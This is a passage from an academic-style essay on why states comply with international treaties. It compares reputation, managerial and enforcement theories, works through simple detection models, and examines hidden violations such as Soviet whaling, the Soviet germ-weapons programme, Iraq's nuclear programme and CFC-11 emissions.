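Guzman treats the state as a single actor that lives indefinitely and protects its reputation. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objects that governments decide whether to comply, and a government doesn't bear all the harm to its state's reputation. Even a government that lasts for years may have planned only for the short term. Gerhard Schröder was chancellor of Germany from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators expected him to lose the 2002 election, and he may have planned on that assumption.

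Delayed detection makes this problem worse. Some violations have stayed hidden for years, long enough for the leaders who ordered them to leave office. A leader who expects such a delay can leave the damaged reputation to a successor, even if the violation is certain to be discovered eventually.

A change of government also affects what others can infer from a state's record. Brewster's example is the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators said had damaged America's reputation for compliance. If other governments blamed the Bush administration's policies, a new president with different views could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed the range of policies American voters would support, repair would take several elections. If they blamed the freedom the constitution gives a president in wartime, repair might require constitutional change or a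 long history of different practice. In that last case the reputation belongs to the state, but no single government can do much to improve or spoil it, so reputation has little influence on its decisions.

The same applies to the ten clean years in the Bayesian example, which might span three governments. If B thinks each election brings in a new decision-maker, its belief should fall back towards 0.8 whenever power changes hands. Strong monitoring would restore that belief within a few years, but under weak monitoring it would hardly rise above its starting point before the next election.

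Brewster also doubts that reputation can do much to enforce treaties whose benefits everyone shares. Guzman thought it especially useful for these treaties, because the other parties lose nothing by distrusting a violator, whereas they would damage the shared good further if they stopped complying in response. But a bad reputation harms a state mainly by keeping it out of future agreements, and members of a climate treaty want every large polluter inside. Excluding a country that misses its emissions target would be worse for the climate than the missed target. Brewster makes the same point about threats to exclude states from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Reputation could still support such treaties if a violator lost opportunities elsewhere, such as in trade, but Downs and Jones doubt that reputation spills over in this way.

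She also argues that the theory is difficult to prove wrong. When the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in 2002 in breach of World Trade Organization rules, Guzman's principles could support the conclusion that it had damaged America's standing in every kind of agreement, or only in trade agreements on politically sensitive industries. If the damage from a lost reputation can be large or small in almost any case, the theory can explain whatever a government does. The two-threshold model has the same weakness. Its predictions are testable only if a researcher can estimate X and Y before the state acts, because an estimate of X taken from the violations themselves will always fit them.

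### When the stakes are highest

Guzman concedes that some temptations are too strong for international law to affect behaviour, and that these are more common in national security than in trade. In his model, they are the cases where a state loses more than X by complying. A secret weapons programme that could decide a war is one such case, and neither reciprocity nor the threat of a lost reputation is enough to prevent it.

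Downs and Jones predict that reputation promotes compliance most in trade and security and least in environmental protection and human rights. They reason that a major shock to security is likely to disturb trade and human rights agreements as well, so other states learn more from a security violation. Their position is compatible with the one above, despite the apparent disagreement, because a security violation may damage a state's reputation unusually badly and still bring an advantage that outweighs the damage.

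Another possibility is that scholars have defined the penalty too narrowly. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, notes that rationalists usually measure lost reputation by the future treaties from which a violator is excluded, which might suggest that law is powerless in security matters. It proposes that violations of international law also harm the violator by becoming focal points for recognising a security threat. A state caught building forbidden missiles would then have to worry about rivals arming against it as well as about its prospects in later negotiations. This penalty could be much heavier than exclusion from treaties, but a state would still avoid it if nobody discovered the violation.

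### From a finding to blame

Real findings are more open to argument than the one in the Bayesian example, where a single finding proves that a state is unreliable. In *Compliance and Contestation*, Morse and Pratt (2019) set out what must happen before a violation has consequences for a state. An international organisation or another actor must identify the violation and inform those who can penalise the state, who must then hold it responsible, conclude that it is more likely to violate again, and treat it differently as a result. Monitoring provides the information, but an accused government can dispute the conclusions drawn from it.

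In December 2001 Sweden sent two asylum seekers to Egypt, where they were repeatedly tortured. The UN Human Rights Committee found that Sweden had violated its obligations. Sweden largely accepted the findings but put most of the blame on Egypt, which had given assurances about the men's treatment and then misled Swedish officials. In 2006 Kyrgyzstan sent asylum seekers to Uzbekistan, with similar results. Like Sweden, it did not dispute that it had sent the men, but it argued that its membership of a regional security organisation had obliged it to hand them over.

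Morse and Pratt expect a government's defence to depend on how much it values the institution. A government that values it little can accuse the monitors of bias. Because that accusation would damage the institution, a government that values it highly is more likely to call the violation an accident. If that fails, it can play down the violation, or apologise and promise to do better. Morse and Pratt think an apology is more likely when voters at home are angry.

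Changing the earlier example slightly shows why the accident defence is worth attempting. Suppose B accepts that even a reliable state breaks the rules by accident in one year out of ten, while an unreliable state still breaks them in half of all years. An unreliable state is then five times as likely to be found in violation, and a finding lowers B's belief from 0.8 to 0.44, rather than to zero as before. If B can be persuaded that reliable states have such accidents in one year out of four, its belief falls only to 0.67. Better detection doesn't help, because p raises the chance of a finding in the same proportion for both kinds of state and so cancels out. Evidence of intent would help, as would a rule so clear that nobody could break it by mistake.

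In *Strategies of Contestation*, Morse and Pratt (2022) tested such defences in a nationally representative survey of Americans, using violations of rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. Some defences acknowledged the authority of the rules and promised to respect them, some distanced the government from the violation, and some attacked the rules or the institution behind them. Every type increased support for the government, though among different groups of citizens, but the defences did not fully undo the damage. The survey measured Americans' opinions of an American government, and foreign governments may be harder to persuade, particularly if they have their own intelligence about what happened.

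## The view that most states comply without being watched, and the reply

The theories of reciprocity and reputation start with a government that looks for profitable violations and asks whether anyone would find out. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that many governments treat their agreements this way. They think states tend to comply and most violations are not deliberate, so help and argument usually work better than punishment. *The New Sovereignty* (1995), their book developing the case, rejects the usual search for treaties with "teeth" and proposes a "managerial" model.

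Chayes and Chayes present the tendency to comply as an assumption. The lawyer Louis Henkin had written that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time, but they knew of no one who had supplied evidence for this. It is not even clear how to count compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They think the opposite claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is just as hard to test. They prefer their assumption because it is more useful to people trying to improve compliance.

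### Why compliance might be the default

Officials don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty every month, so they follow the rules until something important changes. Anyone who proposes breaking one has to persuade colleagues who routinely follow it.

A treaty also binds only the states that consent to it, and years of negotiation usually adjust its terms to what they can accept. Before the talks on protecting the ozone layer, the American position needed approval from the departments of Commerce and Energy, the environment and space agencies, and several other offices. Chayes and Chayes suspect that when violations of a treaty are widespread, the original bargain did not suit those who have to live under it.

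Finally, they argue that governments feel obliged to keep their word. Without the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, they say, the United States would have answered a Soviet missile defence system with its own or with some other limited military or political move. If the Soviet Union had built the same system in breach of the treaty, the reaction would have been uniformly hostile. Their main evidence for a sense of obligation is the care governments take in drafting agreements. This is weak evidence, since a government that cared only about the consequences of being caught would also draft carefully.

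### Violations that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent violations to unclear terms, lack of capacity and the time that social change takes. The GATT's ban on import quotas shows how terms can be unclear. When American steelmakers pressed the Nixon administration for protection, its lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales. Because the United States imposed no official quota, lawyers could argue either way about whether it had broken the rule.

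A government can end its atmospheric nuclear tests just by deciding to, but to cut sulphur emissions it must change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. Early counts can also mislead. The START treaty gave the superpowers seven years to reduce their nuclear arsenals, so a count in the second year would have been weak evidence of whether they would comply.

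In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) replies that a violation can have these causes and still be deliberate. Negotiators may leave a term vague because they could not agree on a clear one, and a government can later use the vagueness as an excuse. Governments also partly choose their capacity, because they decide how much to spend on carrying out a treaty. He also warns that paying violators may lead other states to conclude that compliance is less urgent than they had thought.

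### What transparency does

The managerial remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. Transparency lets states see what the others are doing and why, which helps them coordinate. During the Cold War, Pentagon witnesses repeatedly told Congress that arms control treaties helped American planners by making Soviet forces more predictable.

Verification can also reassure a state that its partner is complying. Suppose that in the missile game violating against a partner who complies were worth 2 instead of 5, with the other payoffs unchanged. A would then prefer mutual compliance to any other outcome and would violate only if it feared that B was about to. If A thinks B will comply with probability x, complying is worth 3x to A and violating is worth 2x + (1 − x), so A complies when x is at least 0.5. An inspection report that raised x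 from 0.4 to 0.9 would therefore lead A to comply without any threat being made.

In the original game, where violating is worth 5, reassurance is not enough. But the management school also thinks that transparency deters violations. Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes as arguing that a high probability of discovery deters a violation by lowering its expected benefit, whether or not sanctions would follow. This is plausible for a weapon whose value depends on surprise. The management school therefore sees a need for monitoring, and disagrees with the enforcement school mostly about what should happen after a discovery.

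Chayes and Chayes expect other governments to ask for an explanation, examine each excuse, and eventually leave the violator to choose between complying and openly defying the rule. Their example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, but this one was 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but after years of American complaints it admitted the violation and agreed to eliminate the radar. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty, because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain against missile defences.

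Besides using persuasion, the United States threatened to withhold cooperation by making progress on future arms agreements depend on the radar. Japan likewise accepted a ban on ivory imports in 1989 after the United States had hinted at trade sanctions and other members had threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto.

### Compliance from inside the state

Related theories explain compliance by causes within each country. Thompson counts the legal scholar Harold Koh, along with Chayes and Chayes, among those who think states internalise an obligation to obey international rules. In the United States and many other countries, treaties become part of domestic law, so an official who ignores one may be breaking the law at home. Officials may also have personal reasons to comply. Chayes and Chayes cite Robert Hudec's observation that early GATT meetings resembled a reunion of the people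 who had drafted the agreement, many of whom would have been embarrassed to break their own rules. Campaign groups also put pressure on governments to comply.

Simmons (1998) notes that some scholars link compliance to a country's type of government, because liberal principles favour the rule of law. Chayes and Chayes are not sure that democracies are more law-abiding. They cite a 1972 ruling by an American appeals court that Congress could denounce treaties if it saw fit.

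Domestic pressure can work when foreign governments don't know about a violation, but it usually requires someone to know. A court can't rule on a secret weapons programme that nobody has brought before it, and a campaign group can't protest against one it has never heard of. Courts and campaign groups may be better placed than foreigners to learn about other violations, such as the mistreatment of prisoners. Dai (2002) observes that treaties differ greatly in how they organise information about compliance. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, the treaty organisation carries out its own inspections. If nobody else could ever find out about a violation, only officials' own sense of obligation would restrain them, although they may also fear that a colleague will expose them.

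The Reagan administration's plan for missile defences in space shows this kind of internal control. Congress insisted that tests follow the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which prohibited testing the components of such a system in space. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each proposed test against detailed, secret rules. The unit typically approved a device because it lacked the power to work as a real component, or had some other limitation that outsiders might not be able to observe. Chayes and Chayes say officials applied the rules conscientiously, but doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Congress was taking an interest, so the officials were not entirely unwatched. Even if every test complied, the Soviet Union could not confirm it, so the unit's work could not provide the reassurance that transparency is supposed to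 give.

### Shallow treaties and deep ones

The main reply to the management school comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who object that states may comply only because they promised little. They point out that a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. The management school's own observation that states shape treaties to suit their interests supports the objection.

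Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so they suggest estimating it from conditions when states signed the treaty or from the trend in earlier years. If pollution was already falling by 4 per cent a year, a promise to reduce it by 5 per cent is shallow.

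Suppose A and B each agree to scrap x units of a weapon. Each gains 10x from the other's cut. Its own cut costs it x², because it scraps the least useful weapons first and more useful ones later. A violation therefore saves A x² in the year it happens. If B discovers it and the agreement ends for good, A loses the net benefit of 10x − x² in every later year. The detection formula used earlier for the grim trigger gives these results at δ = 0.9:

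| Cut (x) | Gain from one violation | Yearly loss if the agreement ends | Lowest p at which A complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 9 | 21 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 11% |

A cut five times as deep multiplies the temptation to cheat by 25 but the yearly benefit by less than three, so compliance requires about nine times the chance of detection. A researcher who studied only treaties with a cut of 1 would find that almost every state complied with hardly any monitoring, but should not expect the same of a treaty with a cut of 5.

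Downs and colleagues make the same point with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even a threat to end cooperation for ever can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but deeper cuts need stronger threats whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

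Downs and colleagues apply the idea to the Montreal Protocol, which Chayes and Chayes treat as a success for assistance and negotiation. The protocol required countries to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from 1986 levels by 2000. That looks deep, but Downs and colleagues report that most of the reductions came before ratification. They cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that polluters were willing to make the cuts voluntarily. However, firms that expected a treaty may have cut early to prepare for it, in which case the treaty caused reductions that this measure counts as voluntary.

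Arms control is a harder case for Downs and colleagues. SALT II fits their argument well, because it lowered the number of launchers and bombers but left room for total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. START, however, cut warheads by about 40 per cent without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, but answer that the cuts look deep only compared with what the Soviet Union had been doing, and that the Soviet political system no longer existed. That may be right for START, but unless researchers choose the comparison in advance, they could explain away any deep treaty that succeeded without enforcement.

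### Fifty environmental agreements

Downs and two colleagues tested the argument on fifty environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and found that deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74.

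The correlation does not show that enforcement made the depth possible, because states that care strongly about a problem may accept both large cuts and strict penalties. The researchers also measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since each agreement was signed, so an ambitious treaty that everyone ignored would count as shallow, and an improvement with some other cause would count as depth. Downs himself calls the measure crude and the study a small first step.

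Under the GATT trade agreement, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto the ruling against it. When members agreed to much larger reductions in trade barriers in the Uruguay Round, they also removed that veto and made permission to retaliate nearly automatic. Downs argues from the negotiating record that they would not have accepted the larger reductions without the stronger enforcement. This is good evidence that governments thought deeper cooperation needed enforcement, although they may have been mistaken.

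### What recorded compliance rates leave out

Downs and Jones describe compliance with treaties as relatively good in general. But researchers can count only the violations that somebody found. If states break a fraction v of their obligations and monitors discover each violation with probability p, recorded compliance is 1 − pv, leaving aside false alarms. Two invented treaties show how misleading this can be:

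| | Obligations broken | Chance of discovery | Recorded compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treaty with inspections** | 10% | 90% | 91% |
| **Treaty without inspections** | 40% | 10% | 96% |

The treaty with four times as many violations has the higher recorded compliance, so anyone who compared the two records might conclude that inspections were useless or even harmful. When the probability of detecting a violation is zero (p = 0), recorded compliance is always 100 per cent, so a high rate can't by itself show that unwatched states comply.

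Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that Japan broke the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s seriously, systematically and often in secret, and that the United States failed to detect most of the violations. One Japanese cruiser, the *Atago*, was 20 per cent larger than announced. Two converted American aircraft carriers also weighed close to 36,000 tons each, when the limit was 33,000. An official who calculated Japan's compliance rate from what the United States knew at the time would have put it much too high.

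Researchers could correct a recorded rate if they knew p, but they can't work out p from the violations that monitors found. They need a second source, such as thorough inspections at randomly chosen sites or government archives opened years later. Archives are also biased, because they are most likely to open after a government has fallen or lost a war.

The management school also points out that states rarely impose sanctions for breaking treaties. Downs replies, much as Thompson does, that states don't need to impose sanctions when the threat of them works, so the rarity of sanctions doesn't show that enforcement is irrelevant.

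### Evidence that could separate the two views

The two schools make different predictions that researchers could test. If most violations are accidents, they should occur mainly where treaty language is vague and governments are poor. If states weigh the gains from cheating against the risk of discovery, violations should be more common where the gains are large and discovery is unlikely, even among rich states with clear obligations. The GATT's record supports the second view. Downs and colleagues observe that the domestic politics of trade protection explain far more of its violations than confusion or incapacity do, and many of the violators were wealthy.

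Attempts to fix a compliance problem also help reveal its cause. Downs argues that if an ambiguity is innocent, states should be eager to clarify it once it causes a dispute, and usually succeed. If they left the term vague because they disagreed, trying to clarify it will reopen the disagreement. Aid provides a similar test, because a state that failed to comply only for lack of money should comply once it has the money.

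The most useful comparison would be between treaties that demanded similar sacrifices, some with close monitoring and some with very little. Researchers would also need a later source that showed what the parties had actually done. If compliance was just as high under weak monitoring, that would be strong evidence for the management view.

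## Do undetected violations cost nothing?

Almost by definition, an unseen violation triggers no reciprocity, retaliation or loss of reputation. The claim that it costs nothing also assumes that it will never be discovered, that hiding it takes no money or effort, and that it doesn't harm the violator in any other way. Some large violations that stayed hidden for years before coming to light can be used to check these assumptions.

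### A third of the catch

The members of the 1946 whaling convention only appeared to observe its quotas, because the Soviet Union was secretly breaking them. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, used Soviet industry reports that stayed secret until after the Cold War to compare what the country told the International Whaling Commission with what its fleets killed:

| | Reported | Killed |
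|---|---|---|
| **Humpback whales, Antarctic** | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| **Southern right whales, Antarctic** | 4 | 3,368 |
| **Fin whales, Antarctic** | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| **All species, Antarctic** | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| **All species, North Pacific** | 169,615 | 194,177 |

Soviet fleets left an estimated 178,000 whales out of their reports over some thirty years from 1948, or one in three of those they killed. Planners in Moscow set production targets without considering how many whales were left, and crews who met the targets earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salaries. Scientists on one fleet wrote in a secret report that 60 per cent of the Soviet catch in the Antarctic was against the rules, and that the fleets would lose all of that share if foreign inspectors came aboard. Norway had proposed such inspectors in 1954. Soviet delegates helped to delay them until 1972, at one point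 insisting that observers on Soviet ships come only from communist countries.

Clapham and Ivashchenko's *A Whale of a Deception* describes how the fleets kept the secret. Each expedition had an official log and a second, true one. A KGB officer told the biologists which species to write down, and crews went ashore in foreign ports only under escort. When a young biologist, Yuri Mikhalev, complained, the authorities stopped his pay for eight months. When he later told the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov, that there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, Ishkov replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!"

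Some people outside the Soviet Union suspected the violation. In 1962 the Soviet Union reported finding two numbered tags in a sperm whale and a fin whale, but the commission's records showed that both tags had been put in humpbacks. Three years later the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough calculated that humpbacks were dying much faster than the known catches could explain, and cited the tags as evidence of illegal hunting. Nobody at the commission followed this up. Norwegian whalers had discussed their own accusations against the Soviets in 1960, but kept quiet at the commission because they feared that the Soviet Union would walk out. The convention also had no procedure for reporting another member's violation. Despite their suspicions, the Soviet Union's partners therefore penalized it no more than if they had known nothing.

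The illegal catches came to light through a chance conversation. In 1992 a South African biologist lacked data on pregnant right whales, and a colleague mentioned this to Alexey Yablokov, a whale researcher who advised President Yeltsin. Yablokov offered records of several hundred, although whalers were supposed to have left the species alone since 1935. In December 1993 he disclosed the whole campaign of illegal whaling at a conference in Texas. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and its last whaling fleet had been idle for six years. Ivashchenko and Clapham mention no penalty for the violations.

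### Germ weapons behind a civilian front

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A British draft had included on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators took it out. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the existing Soviet programme at the end of 1971, months before the signing. From 1975, when the convention came into force, the programme violated it.

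The Soviet biological weapons programme used 40 to 50 facilities, some of them belonging to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants could have begun making germ weapons by the thousands of tons within a year of an order. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the programme's staff at 65,000.

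In October 1989 the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain. The following March, the American and British governments asked Moscow to end the programme, and their leaders and officials raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 under American pressure and promised to dismiss the officers who had run it, but they kept their posts. Russia then agreed to open its military laboratories to visits, but its negotiators stalled over the arrangements until the talks ended in 1996. According to Leitenberg, the three main military laboratories were still closed in 2014.

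That is a mild response to one of the largest treaty violations on record. The United States and the European Union even paid to convert the civilian facilities to peaceful work, which was sensible policy but would do little to deter the next violator. Both Western governments had more important matters to settle with Moscow at the time, including the reunification of Germany, and probably did not want to put agreement on them at risk.

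Secrecy did have disadvantages for the Soviet Union before 1989. The weapons programme couldn't deter enemies who didn't know about it. The country's leaders also lost control of it, and military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. The Politburo discussed destroying the stockpiles in 1986, but destruction apparently didn't begin until late 1989.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors check the nuclear material it declared, but it also ran a secret weapons programme. Davis and Kay write in *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program* that the programme may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991 and employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recalls that the press had speculated about secret work for years, but that there was no hard information.

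It became available because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The 1991 cease-fire terms obliged Iraq to admit inspectors with much wider powers. The Federation of American Scientists describes how the Iraqis buried their uranium enrichment equipment, dug it up again and drove it from site to site. An inspection team caught up with it at a military camp. While guards kept the inspectors waiting at the front gate, a convoy left by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. According to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, Iraq still maintained that it had violated nothing and that it had kept silent for fear of "exaggeration, abuse and aggression".

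Iraq lost its programme after it was exposed, because the inspectors had its main installations destroyed. Without the war, the violation might never have come out. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that Iraq would otherwise have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s. Other states might then have discovered the violation only when they could no longer do much about it.

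Hiding the programme also hurt Iraq later. The Iraq Inquiry reports that Iraq could have built its first nuclear weapon by 1993, two years earlier than British intelligence had assessed before the 1991 Gulf War. The surprise affected later assessments, which tended to judge Iraq's potential on a "worst case" basis. In 2003 American and British forces invaded and found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons. Many other things led to that invasion, but having once hidden a programme of this size made Iraq's denials hard to believe.

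### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol required countries to end the production of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 2010. Reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. Yet Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent rise. The rest did not look like leakage from old stocks, and they concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

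Monitoring stations on one South Korean and one Japanese island then helped to locate the source. They recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air blew over them, and the spikes had grown since 2012. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined these measurements with models of how the wind carries pollution. They traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions to eastern China, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts this at 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest with the same confidence, partly because few monitoring stations can detect regional emissions.

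Journalists and campaigners had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. By 2019 emissions had fallen back, both in eastern China and worldwide.

Unlike the other violations, nothing suggests the government planned this one. Private firms seem to have broken the ban, and the officials responsible for China's compliance may not have known. The violation also came to light sooner, about six years after it began, because the gas that caused the harm was also the evidence. CFC-11 stays in the air for about fifty years, and scientists in neighbouring countries can sample it without anyone's permission.

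The damage did not depend on whether anyone noticed the emissions, but its extent is disputed. The atmospheric scientist Ross Salawitch told the Associated Press (2018) that continued production would threaten the recovery of the ozone layer. EFCTC, a body representing the fluorocarbon industry, replied that the extra emissions added only about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would matter little even if they continued.

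### What a penalty is worth when it comes late

The detection formula used earlier for reciprocity assumed that B discovers a violation in the year it happens or never does. But logbooks, laboratories and witnesses remain, and someone may find them decades later. Suppose instead that a violation, once committed, has a chance p of coming to light in every later year, and that the penalty begins a year after discovery. If the full penalty is L, its expected value on the day of the violation is

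L × [δp + δ²p(1 − p) + δ³p(1 − p)² + …],

which sums to

L × δp/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

With p at 5 per cent and δ at 0.9, this is 0.045/0.145, or about 31 per cent of the full penalty. The violation is certain to be discovered eventually, but the average wait is twenty years, so discounting removes more than two-thirds of the deterrent.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Average wait | Share of the penalty that counts at δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.7 |
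|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 64% | 32% |
| 10% | 10 years | 47% | 19% |
| 5% | 20 years | 31% | 10% |
| 2% | 50 years | 15% | 4% |

Thirty-one per cent of a large penalty can still exceed the gain from a violation. In the missile game at δ = 0.9, A loses 2 a year for ever if the agreement collapses, which is equivalent to losing 20 in the year the losses begin. The expected penalty is 31 per cent of that, or 6.2. A single violation gains A only 2, so A is better off complying, although violating would have been worthwhile if B had only one 5 per cent chance of finding out.

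If A instead cheats every year until B discovers it, its expected gain is 2/0.145, or 13.8, while its expected penalty is still 6.2. Once a state has broken the rules in a way that leaves lasting evidence, returning to compliance doesn't remove the risk of exposure, so it has little reason to stop. This may help explain why secret programmes last so long, although the Soviet ones also had bureaucracies with an interest in continuing them.

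Brewster's objection implies that leaders who expect to leave office soon count even less of the penalty. If they expect to be out in four years and ignore everything after that, only the first four terms of the sum count, and the 31 per cent falls to 14. Ishkov had stopped being minister fourteen years before Yablokov's speech. Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union when the Central Committee expanded the germ weapons programme, had been dead for nine years when Yeltsin admitted it. By then foreign governments were dealing with a new state, and they had little reason to punish Yeltsin, who had confessed, for what Brezhnev had done.

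The two Soviet cases therefore support the claim that hidden violations go unpunished, at least for the people who ordered them. Iraq is the clearest exception, because Saddam Hussein was still in power when the inspectors arrived and his government bore the consequences. The CFC-11 case also counts against the claim, since the illegal producers profited for only a few years before the authorities closed some of them down, but it is weaker evidence of how a government would weigh the risk.

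### What a violator pays before anyone finds out

Keeping a secret takes money and effort. In the missile game, if hiding the extra missiles reduced A's payoff by 2 a round, it would cancel the gain from cheating. If it reduced the payoff by more, A would lose by cheating even when p is zero. How much money and effort hiding takes depends heavily on who is looking. Until 1972 no independent inspector sailed with the whaling fleets, so a second logbook and some KGB officers were enough to hide violations. Once inspectors were in Iraq, the government had to move heavy machinery around the country by convoy. Inspectors may therefore deter some violations they would not have found, because their presence increases the money and effort needed to hide them. None of the histories separates the cost of hiding a programme from the cost of the programme itself, so it is hard to judge how much this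 mattered.

Damaging a shared resource also hurts the violator, but usually not enough to deter it. Suppose an illegal catch is worth 100 to the state that takes it and reduces the present value of all states' future catches by a total of 200. A state that expects a fifth of those future catches, the share the Soviet Union agreed to in 1962, loses 40 and comes out 60 ahead. Its losses would outweigh its gain only if it expected more than half of all future catches. The rest of the damage falls on others. After two Soviet fleets took 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons, shore stations in Australia and New Zealand ran out of whales and closed. The Soviet fleets suffered later. In 1968, inspectors on one of them wrote that whales in the North Pacific were so depleted that there was no point in talking about hunting "legal" ones.

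False reports can do harm beyond the violations they hide. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage the hunting of females, which were actually the more depleted sex. Secret violations may therefore lead a treaty's members to make bad decisions despite good intentions.

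A large violation also requires the silence of everyone who works on it. If Iraq's 7,000 scientists had each decided independently whether to talk, each could have had only about a one in 136,000 chance of talking in a given year for the yearly chance of exposure to stay at 5 per cent. People in such programmes don't decide independently. They are afraid, many know only their own part, and some believe in the work. The Soviet germ weapons programme lasted almost eighteen years after its expansion before a senior defector exposed it, and the whaling campaign lasted longer. But both regimes had to treat their own experts as a danger, and those experts later supplied most of the details. A government that faces a free press and independent courts would probably find such silence harder to secure.

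Finally, partners may take precautions against a violation they only suspect. In 1959 the Japanese scientist Masaharu Nishiwaki mentioned, and rejected, the opinion that it was better to catch as many whales as possible than to leave them to the Soviets. Anyone who acted on that opinion would have made the depletion worse.

Suspicion can have similar effects when it is false. After the United States ended its germ weapons programme in 1969, American agencies kept feeding Soviet intelligence false reports that the work continued in secret. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that this may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the reports had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both statements can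 be true if the reports influenced the scale of one part of the programme but not its existence. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the matter, but they begin only in 1986.

Precautions of this kind deter a violation only if the violation makes them more likely. If B assumes the worst whatever A does, A suffers from B's suspicion even when it complies, so it gains nothing by staying honest. The Soviet Union did attract extra suspicion, for example by sending four whaling fleets to the Antarctic for a quota that two could have filled, but the suspicion had little effect because the other whaling nations did nothing about it.

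### The violations nobody has found

If every hidden violation had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered each year, about a fifth would still be secret after thirty years. A historian who looked only at the violations discovered by then would calculate an average delay of about twelve years, when the true average is twenty. Violations with no chance of discovery would never appear in the calculation.

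The known cases are also unusual. Two came to light around the time the responsible state collapsed and one after a lost war, so we can learn little from them about governments that stay in power. The fourth involved a gas that anyone could measure from abroad. If a violation leaves no such trace and the country's archives stay closed, it could benefit the violator throughout and never appear in the literature.

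Even continuing emissions may not prove a violation. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports continuing releases of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-destroying chemical whose use countries were supposed to phase out by 2010. But the protocol still allows factories to use it as a raw material, so some or all of the emissions may come from legal production.

Exposing one violation sometimes exposes another. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared the true Soviet whaling records with Japan's reports on sperm whales from the same period in the Southern Hemisphere. Before international observers came aboard in 1972, 2.8 per cent of the females that one Soviet fleet killed were of legal length, whereas Japan had reported 98.5 per cent for its own catch of females. The Japanese figures had stood for more than forty years, and without the Soviet confession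 researchers would have had no accurate record to compare them with.

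## Does weak verification erode cooperation?

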